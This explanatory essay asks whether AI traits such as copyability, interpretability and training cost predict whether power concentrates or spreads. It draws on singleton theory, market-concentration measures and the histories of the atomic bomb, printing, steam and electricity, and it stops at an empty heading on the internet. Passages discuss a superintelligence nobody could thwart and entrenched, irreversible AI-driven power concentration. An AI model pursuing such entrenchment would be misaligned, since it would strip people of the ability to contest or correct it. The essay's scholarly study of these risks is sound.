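# Do the design traits of AI systems predict whether power concentrates or spreads?

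## What would it mean for an AI's design to predict who holds power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ from most earlier machines in several technical traits. Anyone who has a finished system can copy it as a computer file, but producing one is very expensive, and even its makers can learn only a little about what it will do by looking inside it. Some writers argue that such traits push the world toward a single dominant power, while others start from the same traits and expect power to stay with many. A trait predicts who holds power if knowing about it in advance would help someone guess the outcome. This is a weaker claim than technological determinism, the view that a technology by itself determines the shape of a society.

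### The trained model and four of its traits

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, a method in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account. Data passes through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. The trained model consists of these weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a little code that applies them to each new input.

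Copyability is how cheaply and exactly someone can duplicate a trained system. The weights are numbers in a file, so a copy works as well as the original, and the owner can run as many copies as its chips allow. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, they are what economists call excludable, meaning the owner can keep others from using them. Once the file gets out, a competitor can run it, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost, as *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on guarding models against theft, points out. Some developers release the file on purpose. In late July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its full Kimi K3 system as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Users can run such a model on their own machines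 and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular task. They get a capable base without paying to train one from scratch, as People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) explains.

Modularity is how far a system consists of parts that people can build, trade and replace separately. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which joins several models of different sizes to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. ChatGPT is modular in that an engineer could change the web search without changing the models. A model itself is less modular, because training sets its weights together and leaves no labelled part for, say, chemistry that a firm could remove and sell. Whole models can still serve as parts. At the end of 2025, developers in Singapore released Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast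 Asian languages built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Legibility is how far people can tell, by inspecting a system, what information it has, what its goals are and what it will do. Researchers mostly call this "interpretability". *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of the difficulty. It used tiny trained networks, each with 51 unnamed inputs and about 2,700 weights. Some had a planted leak, an input that gives the answer away. AI language models were shown only the weights and asked to silence the leaking input, which a blind guess would find once in 51 tries. They did no better than a one-line formula computed from the same weights, and the better of two such formulas found the leak in six networks out of eleven. Specialists with good instruments might do better, so the result doesn't set a limit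 on what inspection can reveal, but the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Even when anyone can download the weights, as with K3, nobody can read them the way an engineer reads a blueprint.

The last trait is cost. Training cost is the one-off expense of producing a model. Running cost is the continuing expense of the computing power, or compute, that each working copy uses. In practice, compute means specialised chips in data centres. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, on evidence from before December 2025. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The need for compute continues after training. Moonshot owned its K3 model outright and could copy it at will, but it lacked the compute to run more copies. *China's open AI strategy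 is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had outgrown its computing capacity.

### One power or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for one end of the scale is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and that its followers enforced on one another. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends,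 as a liberal democracy does.

A multipolar outcome is a lasting state of affairs in which several independent powers remain and none can dominate the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* uses the word more narrowly. It counts artificial superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human actor, and calls an outcome unipolar if a single one shapes the future and multipolar if several do. The two usages can classify the same world differently. If a world government kept a dozen rival superintelligences firmly under its authority, that world would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though a count of its superintelligences would come to twelve.

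Bostrom reasoned from technologies to outcomes. He expected better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, to make a singleton easier to form, and he thought cryptography might hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. He thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He based this partly on the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, a trend that isn't evidence about any particular machine.

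### Development, provision and control

People who disagree about whether AI concentrates power are often talking about different things. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Barnett (2024) argues that concentration can vary independently at three levels: development (who makes the models), provision (who hosts and sells them), and control (who decides what they do). Control could range from all the major systems obeying the US president's direct orders to billions of users each setting their own tasks.

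Kimi K3 is a fair example. One company, Moonshot, developed it (the first level). Once the weights were released, any organisation with enough chips could host it (the second), including firms that had no part in the training, and those firms' customers could use it however they liked (the third). Whether K3 looks concentrated or widely spread therefore depends on the level examined. Spreading a model at one level may even strengthen its maker at another. Krywko suggests that releasing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help the company compete with American developers who keep theirs private.

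Barnett judged in October 2024 that AI development was concentrating in a small number of hands, that there was moderately strong evidence of the same in provision, and that control was more diffuse. The judgement about control depends on how much control a paying user has. Someone who rents a model through a company's website chooses the task, but the company can alter the model, refuse the request or close the account. The company can't do any of this when someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, so treating both users as having equal control makes control look more widely spread than it is.

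### Putting a number on concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, or Herfindahl–Hirschman index in full. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the recipe: take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. For n firms with shares s₁ to sₙ,

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A market of four firms with 25 per cent each scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. If the four firms instead have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the score is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, because squaring gives extra weight to larger shares. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Since n equal firms score 10,000/n, dividing 10,000 by any score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is about 3.3 for the uneven market.

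American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800. Five equal firms score 2,000, and unequal shares raise the score, so any market with five or fewer suppliers exceeds that threshold. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. A merger of the two smallest firms in the uneven market would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. Under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a rise of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market creates a presumption that the merger harms competition. The companies may rebut that presumption, so even the regulators treat the index as a warning and go on to examine the market itself.

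The same calculation works at each of Barnett's levels. For example, if one company develops an open model, four others each host it for a quarter of the customers, and a million users direct it in equal shares, the index is 10,000 for development, 2,500 for provision and 0.01 for control.

Market share is only a proxy for power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's version, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Neither definition includes sales. A firm with nine-tenths of a market has little power over customers who can switch to a rival immediately and at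 no cost. By contrast, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has no share of the market for AI models, but it manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and model developers would face serious problems if it stopped.

Kim and colleagues list some common pitfalls in measuring power, including reducing it to one number and equating it with resources such as money. A Herfindahl index of revenue does both. They propose a composite index of the bases, means, scope and degree of an actor's power over others, but they have not yet calculated any scores, whereas market share data are already available.

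### From a trait to power

Arguments that link an AI's design to the distribution of power follow the same steps. A trait changes what something costs, which changes who can do it, and that changes who can impose their will on whom. For example, the argument that copyability spreads power is that open weights cut the price of obtaining a strong model from hundreds of millions of dollars to roughly the price of a download. Many more companies can then offer the model, so the original developer can no longer dictate terms to customers or decide who goes without it.

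Each step can fail. The first fails when the trait lowers costs for one party only. Any model is easy to copy for whoever holds the file, but if the developer guards the weights, rivals must either pay the full cost of training their own model or attempt a difficult theft. K3 and its closed American competitors are about equally easy to copy as files, but their owners made different decisions about whether to release them, so no one could have predicted from copyability alone which of these models would end up on other people's servers.

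At the second step, another cost may be an obstacle. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which the compute used for training levels off at about that of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, while the compute used for running models grows a hundredfold. A thief who stole the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling about fourfold a year, a rate that cuts it to a sixteenth in two years. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and for anyone serving customers on the scale of the leading companies, that would cost much more than training. Moonshot's halted subscriptions are consistent with this. The levelling-off is an assumption, however, and Bengio and colleagues report that through 2025 developers kept training larger models even as they used more compute to run them.

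The third step fails when people gain an ability but no influence from it. Many firms can host the open models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek because the weights are easy to copy. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting both DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. It is unclear how the order applies to models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's. But a firm that hosts DeepSeek's own models may have the weights and chips and still be unable to sell to federal civilian agencies, because of a decision by a department that doesn't compete in the model market.

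One trait can also start several chains, some of which may concentrate power while others spread it. Because models are cheap to copy, an owner can run thousands of copies of its best model, but so can rivals who obtain the file. Predicting the net effect requires judging whose costs fall further, and whether the power at stake belongs to those who make, host or direct the model. Even if every step in a chain holds, the result may fall well short of a singleton. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" for cases where an actor gains power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can contest or reverse it. A developer that gains a year's lead over its rivals and then loses it has met at most the first of these conditions.

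## Can the traits of a technology decide who holds power?

Writers linked the cost of a machine to the distribution of power long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon of an age is costly or hard to make, and that ordinary people can resist when it is cheap and simple. He allowed for exceptions and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while the strong cannot counter it.

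Orwell's main evidence was the musket. Flintlock muskets were fairly effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere, and he credited them with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could still produce it, and it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Tanks, battleships and bombers reversed the trend because they needed heavy industry. By Orwell's count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945.

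Before Hiroshima, many people thought that almost anybody could build an atomic bomb once physicists learned to split the atom. Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have brought back barbarism or ended the centralised police state. But President Truman's remarks suggested that only three or four countries were capable of the industrial effort needed to build the bomb. Orwell therefore forecast two or three super-states, each ruled by an oligarchy, which would tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another and would keep dominating everyone else.

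This forecast covers two distributions of power, one among states and one between states and the people they rule. A weapon could change the first without changing the second.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine states had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That is at least three times as many as Orwell expected. But the United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of the roughly 12,200 warheads. If they split that share equally, their two arsenals alone give a Herfindahl index of 43² + 43² = 3,698, about the score of 2.7 equal powers, which is close to Orwell's forecast. Counting warheads understates the smaller states' power, though, because a few dozen may be enough to deter an attack.

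Orwell was right that the nuclear powers would avoid fighting one another on the scale of the Second World War, but wrong about the people they ruled. He expected the bomb to make the outlook for subject peoples more hopeless, yet within thirty years nearly all of Europe's colonies in Asia and Africa had become independent. Several of the nine nuclear states, including the United States, France and India, have elected governments.

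The bomb also spread slowly. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The Diplomat's *Why Nuclear Weapons Don't Spread Quickly* (2013) counts seven countries with at least a rudimentary capability within three decades of Hiroshima, and only three more, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, in the nearly four decades after that. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, and no other country has acquired nuclear weapons since 2013.

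Cost alone can't explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five might have it in the 1970s. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only five of today's nuclear powers have acquired it since then, although dozens of states have the money and skill to build one. According to a 1997 essay from the Hoover Institution, the proportion of capable countries that had built the bomb had fallen markedly. Cost may explain why so few states had the bomb in 1950, but by the 1990s many of the states without it could have built one and had decided not to.

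One possible influence on those decisions is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which states without the bomb promise not to acquire it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes the low number of nuclear-armed states mainly to governments that weighed the advantages and drawbacks and chose not to build. The essay compares the early treaty, which had no effective verification, to a picket fence, "more signal than barrier". India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all built bombs, stayed out.

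Alliances are another explanation, because a country that a nuclear power has promised to defend has less need for its own bomb. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies each country by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its adversaries and its allies' protection. Powerful states also directly obstructed other countries' efforts to get the bomb. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) treats the spread of the bomb as the outcome of a market with suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", and describes how the United States and the Soviet Union together closed off one route to the bomb.

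These explanations overlap, and a country such as West Germany fits nearly all of them. The bomb's technical traits still had some influence, because they affected how easily outsiders could interfere. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that a civil nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to attract attention and makes sanctions more painful. Governments had feared since the 1940s that nuclear energy would spread the bomb, and they adopted policies to prevent this, so the forecast may have failed partly because governments acted on it. Any forecast of who will hold power over AI could fail in the same way if people who dislike it act to prevent it.

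Governments can also reverse their decisions about nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. In October, with the United States at war with Iran, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the Iranian government as undecided about staying in the treaty. If Iran leaves and others follow, the number of nuclear states could rise even if the cost of a bomb stays the same.

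### What a machine requires and what it merely suits

Orwell called tanks and battleships "inherently tyrannical", but he didn't explain what it means for a machine to be tyrannical. The political theorist Langdon Winner separated two meanings in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In the strong sense, a technology won't work in practice without a certain form of authority, much as a car won't work without wheels. In the weaker sense, it is strongly compatible with a form of authority but could work under another. Winner also asked whether the authority would exist inside the technical system or in the society around it.

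Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships need some people to command and others to obey, whoever owns them. This is a strong claim about how the technology itself must be run. The solar power advocates Winner discusses made a weaker claim about the surrounding society. They thought small, scattered installations would suit a democracy because communities could understand and run them, but they didn't claim that solar panels require democracy.

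The atomic bomb was Winner's clearest case of a requirement. A weapon so lethal needs a centralised, rigid chain of command, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. But if both can run the same chain of command, the requirement covers only the people who handle the bomb, and it gives little support to Orwell's prediction of despotism. Winner did worry that such authority could spread into the rest of society. For example, if power companies widely used plutonium as fuel, the fear of theft might be used to justify informers, wiretaps and covert surveillance of ordinary citizens.

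Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is closer to the arguments about AI because it starts from the machine's price. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use one profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody seems to have planned this, but the University of California developed the machine, and Winner describes decades of public agricultural research that tended to favour big agribusiness. The harvester's price helped to concentrate tomato growing, and earlier decisions about whom research should serve help to explain why engineers built such an expensive machine.

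Social constructivists object that people choose which technologies to develop, how to design them and what to do with them, so anyone looking for the source of power should study those people. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *War and Technology* (2009) applies this to weapons, arguing that whether a technology does good or harm depends on what humans choose to do with it. Winner himself describes a case that fits this view. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could operate them, and McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone. It would be hard to explain why he bought them from their technical traits alone.

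Winner thought the objection was a useful corrective to naive determinism, but he pointed out that, taken literally, it means technical things don't matter at all. He also thought people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because changing course becomes harder once they have invested in equipment and built habits around it. The history of oil is consistent with this view. Rieder, Sileno and Gordon, in *Concentrated power and economic embeddings in ML & AI*, argue that whoever controlled a few physical choke points in production and distribution could build a monopoly. Those monopolies lasted until governments intervened to break them up.

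### Competition as a filter

Constructivists tend to study particular machines and workplaces, where they find plenty of choice. The political scientist Allan Dafoe accepts that they are often right at that scale, but argues that technology can constrain whole societies over long periods through a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism.

Competition between societies works somewhat like natural selection. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt and how they organise themselves to use them. Some of these combinations make a society richer or better armed than its neighbours. Because societies compete for territory, trade and security, one that refuses an effective technology risks being conquered or left behind unless it copies its rivals. After enough time, the surviving societies resemble one another, although each may have had a free choice at the start.

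From the 1630s, Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact, and for more than two centuries they fought no major foreign war and let their firearms fall behind Europe's. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1873 a new government was conscripting a modern army. Domestic politics explains Japan's weapons well for most of that period, but the change at the end can't be explained without competition from abroad.

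The length of the period matters because small differences in growth compound. Suppose two societies start out equal, and one grows by 3 per cent a year because it adopts a technology, while the other refuses it and grows by 2 per cent. After ten years the first is only about 10 per cent larger, and luck or good leadership could easily hide the difference. After a century it is (1.03/1.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as large, and after two centuries about 7 times.

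If Dafoe is right, the traits of a technology should be a poor guide to which company will lead next year, but a better guide to what the surviving powers will have in common after several decades. Traits should also matter less where competition is weak, as it was for Japan before 1853. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a single unchallengeable authority over the world, would face no competition and could reject an effective technology indefinitely, so Dafoe's mechanism applies only until a singleton forms.

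The history of nuclear weapons fits this theory poorly. Japan and West Germany could have built these weapons, the most powerful in history, but chose not to, and still became two of the richest countries in the world. They may well have adapted effectively by joining an alliance that gave them American protection. But if every arrangement that survives counts as effective, no evidence could count against the theory. The theory makes a real prediction only if someone specifies beforehand which traits will give an advantage.

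Historians also dispute one of the best-known examples. In the usual account, constant warfare drove Europeans to develop gunpowder weapons, new tactics and stronger states, which then let them conquer much of the world. *Myths of military revolution* objects that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the supposed causes of success in Europe. If so, Europeans expanded for other reasons, and the case is weaker evidence that competition selects for military technology. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and suggests that more paths were workable than people assume. It is less clear how far this applies to modern societies, which watch and copy one another much more closely.

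A technology's effect on power can also take decades to appear. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe contrast narrow military inventions, such as nuclear weapons, with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful across most of the economy. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect military strength late and indirectly, by first raising productivity in other parts of the economy. The atomic bomb, by contrast, was used in war within weeks of its first test. If AI is more like electricity, it could take decades to learn which societies have gained from it, and governments may have changed the rules several times by then.

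### AI as a tool for exercising power

Even if competition between societies favours those that adopt AI, that doesn't determine who inside them will benefit. In *The Machinery of Power*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) study this question by looking at what people do when they exercise power. Like Kim and colleagues, they start from Dahl's definition of power as A's ability to change what B does. A can restrict B's options, reward or punish B, give B instructions, or persuade B. To do any of these well, A has to collect information about B, process it to decide on a response, and carry out that response.

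A speed camera goes through all of these steps. It measures a car's speed with radio waves and, if the car is over the limit, photographs the number plate. Software then looks up the owner, and a fine arrives by post. Older machines also helped with the processing. The US government took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but with punched-card machines it tabulated the more complicated 1890 census in two.

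AI extends this to judgements that used to need a person. Shevlane and Dafoe list four abilities that help with all the ways of influencing people: working with images, speech and text as well as numbers; identifying individuals; evaluating behaviour, such as whether an employee was polite to a customer; and predicting how someone will respond. They therefore call AI a "general-purpose power technology", a class that also includes writing, cameras, and doors with locks. These abilities come from ordinary AI research, so banning a few sinister applications, such as automated lip-reading, would not remove them.

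Doing these tasks well is usually necessary for power but rarely sufficient. The owner of a speed camera, for example, also needs the legal authority to issue fines. Shevlane and Dafoe call such things background resources, which also include money and reputation. States and large firms have most of these resources and are best placed to collect data, so the spread of AI may multiply the power of those who already have it. Shevlane and Dafoe say little about which actors would gain most, and they acknowledge leaving out power that comes from ideology or social position, so their conclusion about states and firms is a plausible argument more than a finding.

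Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that making a technology widely available doesn't necessarily spread power. If handcuffs became widely available, for example, the power to make arrests wouldn't spread, because police officers are the ones legally permitted to use them that way. Similarly, an employee can't simply start using worker-monitoring AI on the boss. Shevlane adds that downloading a model lets a person use it but gives them no say over how others use it. Releasing a model widely can even make collective decisions harder, because no community can then enforce rules about its use.

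Shevlane uses the handcuffs analogy, which he calls crude, to defend a policy under which developers keep their models on their own servers and control access. Critics say this policy centralises power with the developers. The analogy doesn't fully answer this criticism, because a developer that can refuse a repressive government can also refuse that government's opponents. Shevlane's remedy is outside regulation of who gets access.

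Orwell's rifles differed from handcuffs in that a rebel could fire one without anybody's permission. Whether cheap AI spreads power will depend partly on how much of its use also needs no permission. A dissident with a downloaded model can write persuasive leaflets without any legal authority, although a government may have far more money to distribute its own. The same model could sort through a city's camera footage to find people who broke a curfew, but the dissident has no access to the cameras and no power to punish anyone.

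## How did power concentrate or spread with past general-purpose technologies?

Printing, steam power, electricity and the internet were used across much of the economy, which makes them closer precedents for AI than the atomic bomb is. Ding and Dafoe also expect a general-purpose technology to keep improving, and printing fits this less well than the other three because the press itself changed little between 1500 and 1800. It is still an early case of a machine that made information cheap to copy.

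The traits of AI models have to be adapted to describe older machines. Copyability here means how easily someone could build another working machine, and legibility means how much a competent engineer could learn by examining one. Fixed cost, the money an owner must spend before producing anything, replaces training cost.

### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. His press was hard to copy because casting the type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony that printers kept secret. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, recounts that Gutenberg sent a servant to a dead partner's home to dismantle a press and destroy the evidence of their work before the heirs could get it. The first known published instructions for casting type appeared in 1540. Until then the knowledge spread mostly through people,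 and nearly all the printers who opened shops across Europe before 1500 were Germans, most of whom had learned from Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices.

The printing press had a moderate fixed cost. A printer who couldn't cast type had to spend four to ten years' worth of a craftsman's wages on equipment, so most such printers needed a merchant or patron to back them. The type was modular, since a printer could break up a finished page and reuse the letters, but a shop couldn't run without the right ink, paper and skilled workers. An observer could easily see how the press worked, but not what the type metal was made of.

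Guilds and governments put up few barriers to the printing press at first, and it spread quickly. By 1500, 205 of 1,811 historic European cities had adopted it, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press.

Dittmar used this uneven spread to measure how printing affected city growth. Cities that had a press by 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities, though they had grown no faster in the century before. Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so he also compared cities by their distance from Mainz. Cities farther from Mainz were less likely to get an early press, but distance had no significant link to growth before printing. This method gave an estimate of printing's effect more than twice as large as the simpler comparison did. Dittmar found no significant effect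 when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead. He couldn't rule out that the cities near Mainz also had the most to gain from a press, which would make the larger estimate too high.

Port cities got most of the benefit from the printing press. Presses printed hundreds of manuals on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which were most valuable to merchants in long-distance trade. Inland cities that adopted the press early grew only slightly faster than those that didn't, and the difference could have been due to chance. The same machine could therefore benefit two cities very differently. City growth is also a measure of prosperity, and gives little evidence of who ruled the city.

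Printing stayed divided among many firms. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* traces more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner-manager died early, the firm's output fell sharply, new firms entered the city's market, and competition there stayed stronger afterwards. Established printers must have been keeping some rivals out, but only weakly, since one death could be enough to let new firms in.

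Rulers lost power at first. Protestant reformers relied on cheap pamphlets to spread their ideas, and the religious wars that followed emptied some of the cities that had prospered from printing. Dittmar thinks these wars may have cancelled part of the economic gain from printing in Germany and the Netherlands. Governments then learned to control printing. In England, the Crown gave a London company of stationers a near-monopoly in 1557, and a decree of 1586 confined presses almost entirely to London, Oxford and Cambridge. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, and printers soon set up in provincial towns. The press itself changed little over this period, so its traits can't explain why printing spread after 1695.

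### Steam

A trained mechanic could work out the principle of a steam engine by looking at one, but building a good copy required an accurately bored cylinder, which few workshops could make in the 1770s. Engines were expensive, but many mines and mills could afford them. They were also fairly modular, because builders could connect much the same engine to a pump, a loom or, later, the wheels of a locomotive.

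Patent law, more than the design itself, made the best steam engine hard to copy. James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton often charged customers a third of what they saved on fuel compared with an older engine. Other builders had to pay, infringe or use a less efficient design until the patent expired.

Britain also tried to keep its industrial knowledge at home. From 1719 Parliament forbade anyone to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, and from 1750 it banned the export of one kind of textile machinery after another. The bans mainly protected the machines that steam would drive, since Boulton and Watt could sell steam engines to foreigners. But skilled workers still took the knowledge abroad, and the bans failed. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed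 for America in 1789 having memorized the design of the spinning machines, and had them running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son's works near Liège later sold steam engines across the Continent. Parliament lifted the ban on emigrating artisans in 1824 and the last of the export bans in 1843.

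Customs officers could search ships for spinning frames, but a good mechanic could understand how the machines worked and leave with most of the important details memorized. The bans may still have delayed foreign competition. Slater reached America about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame, and Britain remained the leading industrial power for most of the following century.

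Steam spread power among a handful of states while giving them more power over everyone else. By 1914, the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing, and the gap between these few industrial countries and the rest of the world had widened greatly. During the First Opium War of 1839–42, armed British steamers fought their way up Chinese rivers, and China had nothing comparable to stop them.

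Lancashire's cotton industry had hundreds of competing mill owners. None dominated, but together they put the handloom weavers, who had worked in their own cottages, out of business. Steam's effect on rulers and citizens is hard to judge. Factory owners gained control over the hours and pace of work, and governments could move troops by rail to put down a revolt. Factories also brought many workers together, which made it easier for them to organise, and Britain legalised trade unions in 1824 and widened the vote in 1832 and 1867. How far steam caused any of this is uncertain, since autocratic Russia built railways too.

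### Electricity

Electricity was highly modular and had a very high fixed cost. Once suppliers settled on standard voltages, customers could plug in lamps and motors from any maker. But a supplier had to pay for a power station and miles of wire before it sold any electricity. A second set of wires down the same street would have doubled the expense without adding a customer. Economists call this a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Engineers understood the equipment well and could copy it if their country had an electrical industry.

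In the United States, utilities in many towns came under one owner because of finance, not because each was a natural monopoly in its own town. Holding companies, firms that exist to own shares in other firms, bought local utilities and then bought one another. Suppose a utility has shares worth $100 million, and half of them are enough to control it. Company C buys that half for $50 million. Company B controls C with half of C's shares, worth $25 million, company A controls B with $12.5 million, and a promoter controls A with $6.25 million. Each layer halves the money needed for control, so the promoter controls the $100 million utility with a sixteenth of that amount. Promoters needed even less when the companies raised part of their capital from bonds and non-voting shares.

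By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry. If they had been equal in size, they would have added only about 8 × 9.1² ≈ 660 points to a national Herfindahl index, far below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. But a household could buy from only one company, so its local market would have scored 10,000, the maximum. The national index would not have shown either these local monopolies or the pyramid of ownership above them.

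Samuel Insull's utility holding company group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The Act generally limited each holding company to one connected system and allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a utility. Over the next two decades, regulators broke up most of the big groups. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

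Other governments took over the electricity industry. Ontario set up a public power commission in 1906, and France nationalised most of its suppliers in 1946. In 1948 Britain merged more than 500 local suppliers, many of them already municipal, into a state system that it began to sell off in 1990. Generators and wires worked much the same way in all these places. Their high fixed cost explains why a town had one supplier, but law determined whether a promoter, a city or a nation owned it.

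Ownership also affected who got electricity. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had grid power, because private utilities saw little profit in long rural lines. After 1936 the federal government lent money to cooperatives owned by the farmers they served. Electricity also worked under state ownership in the Soviet Union, where the government adopted a national electrification plan in 1920 and ran the grid as a branch of the state.

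Some writers expect general-purpose technologies to even out power among states, since private firms develop them and sell to anyone. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, considers this a real possibility for AI if military uses stay close to civilian ones, but notes that expensive computing could instead give rich states a greater advantage. Ding and Dafoe tested this view in the case of electricity by comparing the British and Russian armed forces up to the First World War.

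Russia had some excellent military electricians. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan later sent a delegation to study at its mine school. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported crucial parts, and its electricity generation per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The army suffered a massive defeat. Britain, which had a strong civilian industry to draw on, tracked German submarines by their radio signals.

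Ding and Dafoe used submarines to test whether Russia lagged with electricity because it was poor or its officers were conservative. Submarines appeared at about the same time but had few civilian uses, and Russia nearly kept up. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as any abroad, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. Poverty or conservatism should have held back both technologies, so the contrast supports the idea that electricity in particular needed a broad civilian base. But the comparison covers only two countries, and a submarine fleet needs far fewer skilled people than an electrified army, which might also explain why Russia did better with submarines.

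Electrification was also slow, with most of its effect on American factories coming in the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. By analogy, Ding and Dafoe suggested in 2023 that AI might not have its full military effect until around the 2050s. That date depends on AI spreading as slowly as electricity, which required people to build power lines and train electricians. AI may spread faster because people can download it and it can do some of the engineering itself.

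### The internet

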